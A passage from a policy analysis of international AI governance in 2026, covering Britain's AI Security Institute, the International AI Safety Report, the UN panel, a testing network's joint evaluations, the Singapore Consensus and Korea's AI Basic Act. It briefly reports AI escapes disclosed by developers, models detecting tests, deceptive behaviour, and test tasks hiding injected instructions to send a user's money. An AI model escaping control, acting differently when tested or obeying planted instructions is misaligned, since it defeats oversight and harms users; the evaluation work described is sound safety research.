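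Narayan defended the arrangement to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A member suggested that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but has no such system for AI. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute works with developers beforehand, and called the combination "an appropriate starting position."

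The government became more worried in the autumn. On October 12 it announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

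The committee of MPs identified ten gaps. Among them, the government cannot demand access to a model or halt its deployment, developers do not have to report incidents, and there are too few controls on models that companies use internally. American bills such as Schatz-Warner and the FRONTIER Act address these same four problems, so Britain lacks much the same powers here as the United States. Burnham told MPs on November 30 that he wanted "a new conversation about AI" and an international agreement in 2027. In early December Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

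### Whether compulsion would work better

Voluntary testing was quick to start. The AI Security Institute began work in 2023, whereas the European Commission could not compel a developer to cooperate until August 2026. A developer may also be more willing to show unfinished safeguards to testers who cannot punish it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. The think tank still wanted a narrow law on frontier AI, but another body could hold the powers.

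Separating the two jobs would not entirely solve the problem. Developers might show the institute less if it passed its findings to a regulator, but without those findings the regulator would lack some of the best evidence in the country.

Testers who depend on goodwill could also become reluctant to publish bad news. Davies's launch-day post about Fable suggests the institute was not very timid in June, but Anthropic was still giving it models then. Developers can now also turn to private evaluators such as METR, which work inside American companies, so they need the British testers less. If the institute lost access to models, it would probably also find it harder to recruit, since early work on the best models is one thing it can offer people who could earn more elsewhere.

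Even a law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Only selected American organizations could use the model at first, so a duty to test models before selling them in Britain would not have applied. Parliament could go further and make access to all of a developer's frontier models a condition of selling any of them in Britain. Anthropic would then have had to choose between submitting Mythos 5.1 and giving up its British customers. But if the US government barred foreigners from a model, as it did in June, the company could not satisfy both governments.

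## International reports and the network of government institutes

A government that can't get an unreleased model from its developer can still study the published evidence about AI and agree with other governments on how to test models that anyone can download. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel assess the evidence for governments, while ten government institutes work together on testing methods in an international network (the Network). None of the three can order a developer to do anything.

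The Trump administration declined to back the latest safety report and voted against appointing the UN panel's members, but it has stayed in the Network.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for the report in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and he also led one of the drafting groups for the EU code. The UN's climate panel inspired the project, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but they have no such veto over the AI report.

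A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The writers decided which comments to accept, so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not remove it.

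Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the report's reviewers. They know things about their models that no outsider does, but they have an interest in a mild report, so it matters that the writers made the final decisions about the text. The writers cannot demand documents from developers and do not recommend policies. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila run the secretariat, so the project depends heavily on British support.

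One edition a year was too slow for the field, so the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had two shorter updates that year. The first, in October, covered new AI capabilities, such as working for longer without human help. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

### What the two editions found

The first edition appeared in January 2025, about two weeks before the Paris summit. According to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, it described how AI could worsen a wide range of problems, including biological attacks, the manipulation of public opinion, copyright infringement and damage to the environment. The second edition dropped copyright, privacy, bias and the environment, and concentrated on risks from the most capable models.

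Bengio and colleagues also had more real events to report by then. Criminals and government-linked hackers were using AI in their attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Models were also increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

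The International AI Safety Report 2026 used only evidence published before December 2025, so some of its findings dated quickly. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By April 2026, when Mythos Preview took over a whole simulated network in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the half-hour figure was no longer a good guide to what the best models could sometimes do.

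The February report also concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July do not refute this, because the companies regained control. Still, an official who had read only that report would have been poorly prepared for the escapes.

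The first edition of the International AI Safety Report carried the US Commerce Department's name. The second edition's list of governments and organizations that nominated experts to its panel includes China, India and most close US allies, but not the United States. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final text. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or wanted fewer international commitments.

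The report lost little expertise without the US government's endorsement. People from Harvard, Stanford and MIT helped write it, and American developers reviewed it. The missing endorsement may matter more in Washington, where a member of Congress who wants a law on frontier models can no longer say that the US government endorsed the latest edition.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a panel of 40 AI experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss policy. The resolution passed by consensus, although the United States forced a vote on a different text the same day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

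The US position hardened within a month. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a UN debate in September that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, Axios (2025) reported. CSIS noted that the US government stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue that month, but Microsoft and Meta took part.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, according to Newsday. Ukraine abstained over concerns about the Russian nominee. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection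 Unit Members*. The panel had not yet published a report, so her objection was to the UN's role rather than to any findings.

Bengio chairs this panel too, together with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, its first, came out on July 1 and warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Bengio said at the time that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behavior by AI systems (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Mila adds that the panel leaves out military AI and considers the evidence on some subjects, such as the effect on whole economies, too uneven for firm conclusions.

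| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Experts | Independent writers, with advice from government nominees | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly for three years |
| Subject | Risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Opportunities and risks of AI in general, except military uses |
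| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| US position | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members |

The safety report is more useful to a government that wants to regulate frontier developers because it covers their models in more depth. The UN panel covers more subjects and answers to nearly every country, so its findings may be harder to dismiss as the view of a few rich ones.

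The first full meeting of the Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes, which include the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, but not the testing of frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes a meeting about the risks of a widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. A country that wanted the meeting to make up for missing US rules on frontier models would have been disappointed.

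Governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They will meet again in New York in May 2027. The new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, also have to organize talks between governments in time for a UN review in September 2027. These talks, the closest the process comes to negotiating rules, will cover "common understandings" about the main priorities.

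### The Network and its new name

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, under American leadership. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the members work toward a consensus on companies' safety frameworks. The members have since chosen a narrower subject, the science of testing.

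The Network's members met in Vancouver in the summer of 2025, after the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the South Korean institute said the members had discussed renaming the Network too, but some had objected. The members agreed to keep working together despite their governments' different policies, and decided that Britain would take over the leadership from the United States after November.

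After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The United States had given up the leadership of the Network but remained a member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the official reasons for CAISI's participation, which are to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence." A week after that statement, Kratsios repeated at the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally'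 rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible because China does not belong to the Network, the Network's advice is not binding, and American companies may find it easier to sell models abroad if foreign governments test them by American methods.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. They plan to work on AI agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The post still lists the United States as a member.

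### A joint test in ten languages

The Network also runs joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second, which examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili or Telugu as in English, and whether another AI model can reliably grade the answers. Singapore's institute led the work. The listed participants include every member of the Network except the United States.

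They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Anyone can download these models, so the institutes did not need the developers' cooperation, but neither was among the most capable models. The test had several steps:

1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.
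2. They translated the prompts into nine other languages, which produced over 6,000 new ones.
3. Singapore put the prompts to both models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. People who knew the language reviewed the answers and recorded where they disagreed with the AI judge.

The safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, with results within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. They worked best against intellectual property violations and worst against jailbreaks. In Mandarin, Swahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The AI judge was good enough for a first check, but people still had to review the subtler cases.

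Vij and colleagues call these results indicative. They ran the test once in each language with few reviewers, and some of the translations were too literal. They also did not reveal which model got which score, so the results could not harm either developer's reputation or help a customer choose between them. Google had in any case already released a successor to Gemma 2.

The members did not have equal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration" from the African side, because Kenya reviewed the Swahili answers but did not choose the models or define the measures. The criticism has some merit, because an institute that only grades answers doesn't learn to run tests itself. Kenya got a larger role in the next exercise.

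The third test covered AI agents, which can use tools and act for a user. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 158 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it did the harmless part of the job and ignored the instruction. Britain led a separate set of tests on hacking. The list of participants again omits the United States.

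### The first best-practice document

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is the Network's first guide for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers tests that a computer can grade. It advises evaluators to decide exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to avoid tests on which all the leading models already score highly.

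Much of the advice is about getting a model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can hide an ability. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may only be fitting it to those questions. The remedy is to split the questions by purpose. With 200 chemistry questions, for example, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, about 150 to find the best prompts and settings, and the last 46 only for the final score.

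Evaluators should also compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgments, keep full records and report how uncertain the results are. They should check whether the model cheated, for instance by looking up the answers online, and report any sign that it detected it was being tested.

This advice is sensible, but the guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, experiments on whether a model helps people do harm, and most of the special problems of testing agents. The omitted material includes the tests that matter most for biological weapons and loss of control. The guide assumes that new evaluators will start with automated tests, so the omissions make sense for them, but a frontier developer's own testers probably learned little from it.

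The guide also relies heavily on American work. NAAIMES builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2, and refers readers to it throughout. NIST said in February that the members' early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. On testing methods, then, the allies are using some of the US federal government's work rather than replacing it.

### How the work reaches a developer

The Network's guide connects most clearly to developers' obligations through the EU code of practice. Signatories to the code must show that their tests measure what they are supposed to, that the results hold outside the test and that others can reproduce them. The guide mentions these requirements in a footnote and explains how to meet some of them, so a developer could follow it when preparing a report for the AI Office. The code does not refer to the guide because the guide came out a year later.

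The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art," a standard that goes beyond accepted best practice. The AI Office could therefore treat the Network's advice as a minimum, whether or not developers had adopted it, but the code does not require the office to do so. The office could also use the advice in its own tests. Its safety unit contributed to the Network's recent series of posts on testing, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian post in the series. Some of the people who may one day judge a developer's tests are therefore helping to write the Network's advice.

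The influence of the International AI Safety Report is harder to trace. The first edition came out while Bengio and the other experts were drafting the code, and Marietje Schaake, who led another drafting group, was a senior adviser to the report. The four risks that the code requires developers to address each have their own section in the 2026 edition. But developers were already testing for hacking and biological weapons risks, so the overlap does not prove that the code took its list from the report.

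California's SB 53 gives international guidance another way to influence companies, because it requires large developers to describe how they take account of international standards and industry best practices. The Network's guide is not a formal standard, and the law lets developers decide how much to use such documents. Companies also influence the international documents. The safety report uses companies' frameworks as evidence of how the industry manages risk, and the Network's guide refers readers to a testing protocol from METR, which works closely with developers.

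No developer is publicly known to have changed or delayed a model because of the safety report, the UN panel or a joint test. Some may have done so privately, but so far these efforts seem to have had an effect mainly through people who also work on binding rules.

### Whether shared evidence prepares rules or replaces them

Supporters can argue that governments need this work before they can regulate well. A law that requires a developer to test for loss of control achieves little if nobody agrees on what a good test is. If governments disagreed about a model, a common method would help them find out whether the disagreement came from running different tests. Developers might also accept rules more readily if one set of tests satisfied ten governments.

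The climate panel is a partly encouraging precedent. It published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later. But global emissions kept rising for decades, so agreement on the evidence did not lead governments to do enough about it.

Critics can reply that reports and networks give governments something to do instead of regulating. Britain is the best example. It helps run the safety report's secretariat and coordinates the Network, and its AI minister wrote a foreword to the report's 2026 edition, but it has no law on frontier AI. A government can easily welcome a report without recommendations, because it can agree with all of it without changing any policy.

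Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Still, both groups carefully describe the gaps in the evidence, and a government that wants to delay can cite those gaps.

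The timing of the EU's law weakens both arguments. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the first full edition of the safety report and the Network's founding meeting, so it decided to regulate without either. Britain has had the same evidence as the EU since then and has not passed a law, which suggests the obstacle is political. Shared evidence seems more useful once a government has decided to regulate and must settle details such as what counts as an adequate test. If Congress passed the Schatz-Warner bill, for example, the new AI Safety Board could base its first standards on the Network's methods, and it would already have American officials who had helped develop them.

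## Singapore, India and South Korea as new venues

The EU can fine American developers and Britain can often test their models, but neither has much influence over Chinese developers. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the EU code, and Britain's best-known tests are of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Singapore has got researchers from American and Chinese companies to work on the same document. India has more than 1.4 billion potential customers and often speaks for developing countries. South Korea has a large chip industry and a law on frontier AI, which Britain still lacks. All three governments want AI mainly for economic growth, which limits what safety organizations can get from them.

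### The Singapore Consensus

On April 26, 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had written a first draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing research plans, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that all participants could comment, in writing and in person, and that the committee revised the text several times to keep the points of broad agreement. Participants spoke for themselves, so the text does not commit any company or government.

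The consensus covers three areas of research. In risk assessment, researchers measure how likely and how severe a harm would be, for example by testing whether a model could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack. In development, they try to build systems that do what their designers specify. In control, they monitor systems in use and find ways to intervene when something goes wrong.

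Song and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of this work because it gives nobody a competitive edge. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison is reasonable for research on testing, but aircraft makers answer to regulators who can ground a plane, and nobody at the meeting had comparable power over AI models. The participants left out AI policy research, which probably made it easier for Americans and Chinese to agree.

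The second meeting, on May 18 and 19, 2026, drew people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. None of those four Chinese companies was on the 2025 list, although Chinese universities and laboratories were. Five of the steering committee's 14 members came from organizations in China, up from two of eight the year before.

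Meta and Alibaba sent researchers to the two-day meeting in Singapore, although both stayed out of the EU code. Attending commits a company to far less than signing the code, so it is little evidence of whether either would accept binding rules. The US government seems to have stayed away. Both contributor lists include people from the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but neither includes anyone from CAISI or any other US federal agency.

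The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes faster repair of software flaws and shared reporting of serious incidents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and better safeguards for models that anyone can download. They estimate that these downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

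Two of their proposals, both still research topics, would help with problems that existing laws handle badly. The first is secure infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold. The EU code and the Schatz-Warner bill are both weak on internal deployment, partly because officials may never hear of it. The second is hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets, which any agreement between the United States and China would probably need.

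The 2026 consensus leaves out regulation but also contains an argument for it. It concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them, which a list of research priorities can't provide.

### Singapore's guidance on agents and its institute

A companion report on AI agents, published with the 2026 consensus, has ten principles for companies that build or use them. "Least privilege," for example, means giving an agent only the access it needs for the task. "Traceable identity" means people can tell which agent did something, and "interruptibility" means they can stop the agent. For each principle, the companion report describes existing rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, along with technical methods developers already use.

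The principles are voluntary, but they are specific enough to apply. In the British institute's July incident, for example, applying least privilege more strictly would have limited the agents to the sites that held the tools they needed. The principles for groups of agents working together are less useful because researchers do not yet know how to test such groups well.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, while a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, helps run the annual meetings. The institute led one of the Network's joint tests and spent six months testing with South Korea's institute whether AI agents leak data. Each institute ran twelve scenarios with its own software. Both found that an agent could do a job flawlessly and still leak sensitive information, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account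 by the American safety nonprofit FAR.AI of a meeting it held in July.

Kim Myuhng-Joo, who represented the Korean institute at the workshop, concluded that countries can cooperate without the same laws, as long as they share methods and trust each other's evidence. The study supports him on methods, but it did not test what happens when only one of the two governments wants to act on a finding.

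### Safety organizations in Singapore

The Future of Life Institute has become more visible in Singapore. The 2026 document lists seven of its people, including one on the meeting's secretariat. The 2025 edition lists four, counting co-founder Max Tegmark, who appears under MIT. This increase is better evidence of a new interest in Asia than Mark Brakel's attendance in 2025. It suggests that the institute's work grew, but does not show that the institute did less in Washington.

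Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, provided a member of the steering committee, one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat. ControlAI and The Future Society sent people both years. FAR.AI also held the *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). These organizations helped produce a document that Chinese and American developers worked on, including one that says outside authorities should be able to learn about internal deployments. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of the document.

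Singapore's interests help explain both the success of the meetings and their limits. The city-state has no frontier developer to protect, so neither side has much reason to suspect it of favoring a national champion. But it depends on trade with both powers and would risk their trust if it proposed binding rules on either's companies. The consensus also presents safety largely as a way to get more people to use AI. Song and colleagues want to leave "maximal space for innovation," and the 2026 edition calls doubts about the reliability of agents a barrier to adoption. This argument is a good way to persuade companies to fund research on reliability, but it gives them no reason to delay a profitable model that customers already trust.

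### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a global AI summit, the fourth in the series, which lasted five days. Hersey (2025) looked ahead to it a year earlier in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* and did not expect any global agreement on rules. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had told the Paris summit that he wanted open-source systems, unbiased data and wider access to technology. He said some people worried about machines surpassing human intelligence, but only humans held the key to their shared future.

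The declaration follows those priorities. In the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the signatories endorse work in seven areas:

- access to computing and other AI resources;
- economic growth and social good;
- secure and trusted AI;
- science;
- access for disadvantaged groups;
- skills;
- energy efficiency.

The words "safety," "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the text, while "voluntary" appears ten times.

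The signatories come nearest to the Bletchley agenda in a short passage on secure and trusted AI. They recognize the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures," and mention a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices. Earlier texts had already been weakening. Hersey reports that a draft of the Paris declaration would have committed governments to monitor companies' progress on their Seoul promises, while the final version only noted the promises. The New Delhi text does not mention the promises.

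The embassy lists 89 endorsers (87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund), and two more countries joined later. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran all signed. The New Delhi text mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and treats the environment mainly as a matter of efficiency, so it met most of the conditions that Washington had reportedly set for the Paris declaration. The US could therefore sign in the same week that its delegate rejected global governance of AI.

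The result suggests that Ó hÉigeartaigh was right to advise against steering this summit back to the Bletchley agenda, because 91 parties are unlikely to agree on a declaration that says much about a danger only a few of them could cause.

The company commitments that drew the most attention were financial. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment boost at $200 billion. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of more than $250 billion for infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Such pledges often shrink or take many years to fulfil, but they show what the government hoped to get from the summit.

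### India's market and its absence from the Network

India could in principle influence American developers through its market, as the EU does. A developer that wanted Indian customers would be reluctant to ignore an Indian rule on testing. But the government would have to be willing to lose some of the investment it had just used a summit to attract. Many Indian customers also pay little or nothing for AI, so the market may be worth less to a developer today than its size suggests.

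The Indian government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with the work spread across universities and other partners. The Network had held its founding meeting two months earlier, which may explain why India was not a founding member. It is unclear why India had still not joined by July 2026. One guess is that India prefers bodies open to all developing countries, such as the UN, to a group of ten in which most members are rich.

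India does take part in technical discussions outside the Network, since an official from its electronics and IT ministry contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But its absence from the Network left members without an Indian institute to help choose the questions or judge the answers when they tested safeguards in Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers in India.

Safety organizations achieved less in New Delhi than in Singapore, at least in the written outcomes. The declaration has no passage on frontier models that they could claim as their work. The Trusted AI Commons might be of some use to them, because anyone could add tests for dangerous capabilities to it, but nobody has to run them. The organizations most likely to benefit are those working on questions India already cares about, such as whether safeguards work in Indian languages.

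### The Korean AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The National Assembly had passed it in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it was not a response to the American change of course. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, called South Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI, though the EU, as a bloc, had applied duties to model developers since August 2025. Jie also reported that the science ministry, which enforces the act, had designed it mainly to help the domestic AI industry grow.

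The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medicine or lending. Developers of the most powerful systems have separate safety duties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both the high-impact rules and the rules for the most powerful systems.

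According to Yoon (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, the duties for the most powerful systems under South Korea's AI Basic Act apply only if a system meets three conditions: its training used at least 10^26 computing operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it threatens grave harm to basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a company that crossed the EU threshold after 29 days of training would need about 290 days to cross South Korea's.

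The third condition could matter more than the first. In the EU, a developer above the threshold has to prove that its model is an exception. In South Korea, a developer could accept that its model was large and modern but deny that it threatened basic rights, and so argue that the safety duties never applied.

A developer that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the risks of its system, monitor the system continuously, and send the ministry the results. A draft notice from the ministry added reporting deadlines and rules on managing incidents, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

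### How the act reaches American companies

The act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It requires some foreign companies with no address or office in Korea to appoint a local representative. In September 2025 the ministry said these would include OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

A foreign company needs a representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which the lawyer Lee Su-kyung sets out in Lee (2026), *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*:

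- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year;
- an earlier fine under the act's provision on corrective orders.

The representative submits the safety results to the ministry and checks that certain documents are accurate and current. If the representative breaks the law in doing this, the law treats the company as having broken it. The ministry therefore has someone in the country to question. The British government cannot require a developer to provide such a person.

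The penalties are small. The maximum fine for any breach is 30 million won, about $21,000, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A company that fails to appoint a representative owes 20 million won, about $14,000, which is probably less than a representative would cost. The ministry can impose fines for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore seem to face no fine unless it also disobeyed an order to do one.

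| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Other conditions | State-of-the-art technology and grave risk to basic rights | None, but the developer can try to prove an exception |
| Maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion | About €18,000 | €600 million |
| Earliest date for fines | January 2027 | August 2026 |

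For a company with an annual turnover of about €20 billion, the European maximum fine is €600 million, more than 30,000 times the Korean maximum of €18,000. Such a company takes in €18,000 about every half minute and €600 million in about 11 days. The Korean fine can't deter a frontier developer. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is more serious, because a suspended developer would lose its Korean revenue. The fine for ignoring a suspension is just as small, but a company with many Korean customers is unlikely to want to defy the government in public.

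The ministry is not yet using most of these powers. It announced a grace period of at least one year, which covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. Compliance is therefore largely voluntary until at least January 2027, as it is in Britain.

### Disputes over the act's scope

Most of Korean companies' questions about the act have little to do with frontier models. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, and 212 of them (46%) were about the duty to tell users about AI, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho, 2026). This is to be expected, since thousands of companies use generative AI and very few could train a model with 10^26 operations.

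Companies and lawyers also disagree about AI that a company uses only internally. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, asked for 19 changes to the rules. It complained that internal AI faced the same regulation as services for customers, as Park (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won worried that the act could miss some internal AI, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The act applies to companies that "provide" AI, and a bank that builds its own system to screen loans could claim that it provides loans and not AI. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, she said.

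An American developer could make the bank's argument about an unreleased model that only its own engineers use, and add that the model had no effect on the Korean market. The Korean act is therefore no clearer than the EU's about internal deployment, and because of the year's grace period, nobody has had to test either argument.

The computing threshold has critics with opposite aims. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, said in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that such thresholds were blunt and that the act burdened companies with paperwork instead of judging how their systems perform. Kim Myuhng-Joo of the Korean institute also told the FAR.AI workshop that computing power is a poor guide to risk, because a small specialized model can do serious harm and an ordinary one becomes more dangerous when given tools. But he wants the trigger for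 compulsory safety tests to also depend on what a model can do, how independently it acts and how many people use it. This broader trigger would cover more models and be harder for developers to predict.

Members of the National Assembly are already trying to change the act. They introduced nine bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn, 2026). One, from the opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would avoid the dispute over the three conditions, since officials could name a model directly. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what their agents may do.

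In November the South Korean government said it would use the Basic Act and other existing laws where it could, and write new ones only for gaps such as defense and security (Seoul Shinmun, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026). Rules on the most dangerous models could come under existing laws or require new ones.

### Safety work in Seoul and the government's priorities

The Korean AI Safety Institute held its second international conference on July 7 and 8, 2026. Its partners included Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026). FAR.AI's workshop the day before drew nearly 200 people from developers, universities, governments and safety organizations. The timing was due in good part to a machine learning conference in Seoul that week, which had brought many of them there anyway.

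Safety organizations gained access to Korean officials and researchers at these events, but there is no sign so far that they have changed the act. Their best opportunity will probably come when the ministry decides how to use its powers after the grace period. The institute is also building ties with its neighbors. In October, 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, on topics such as multilingual testing. Akinai (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, notes that the institutes announced no agreement or further joint work.

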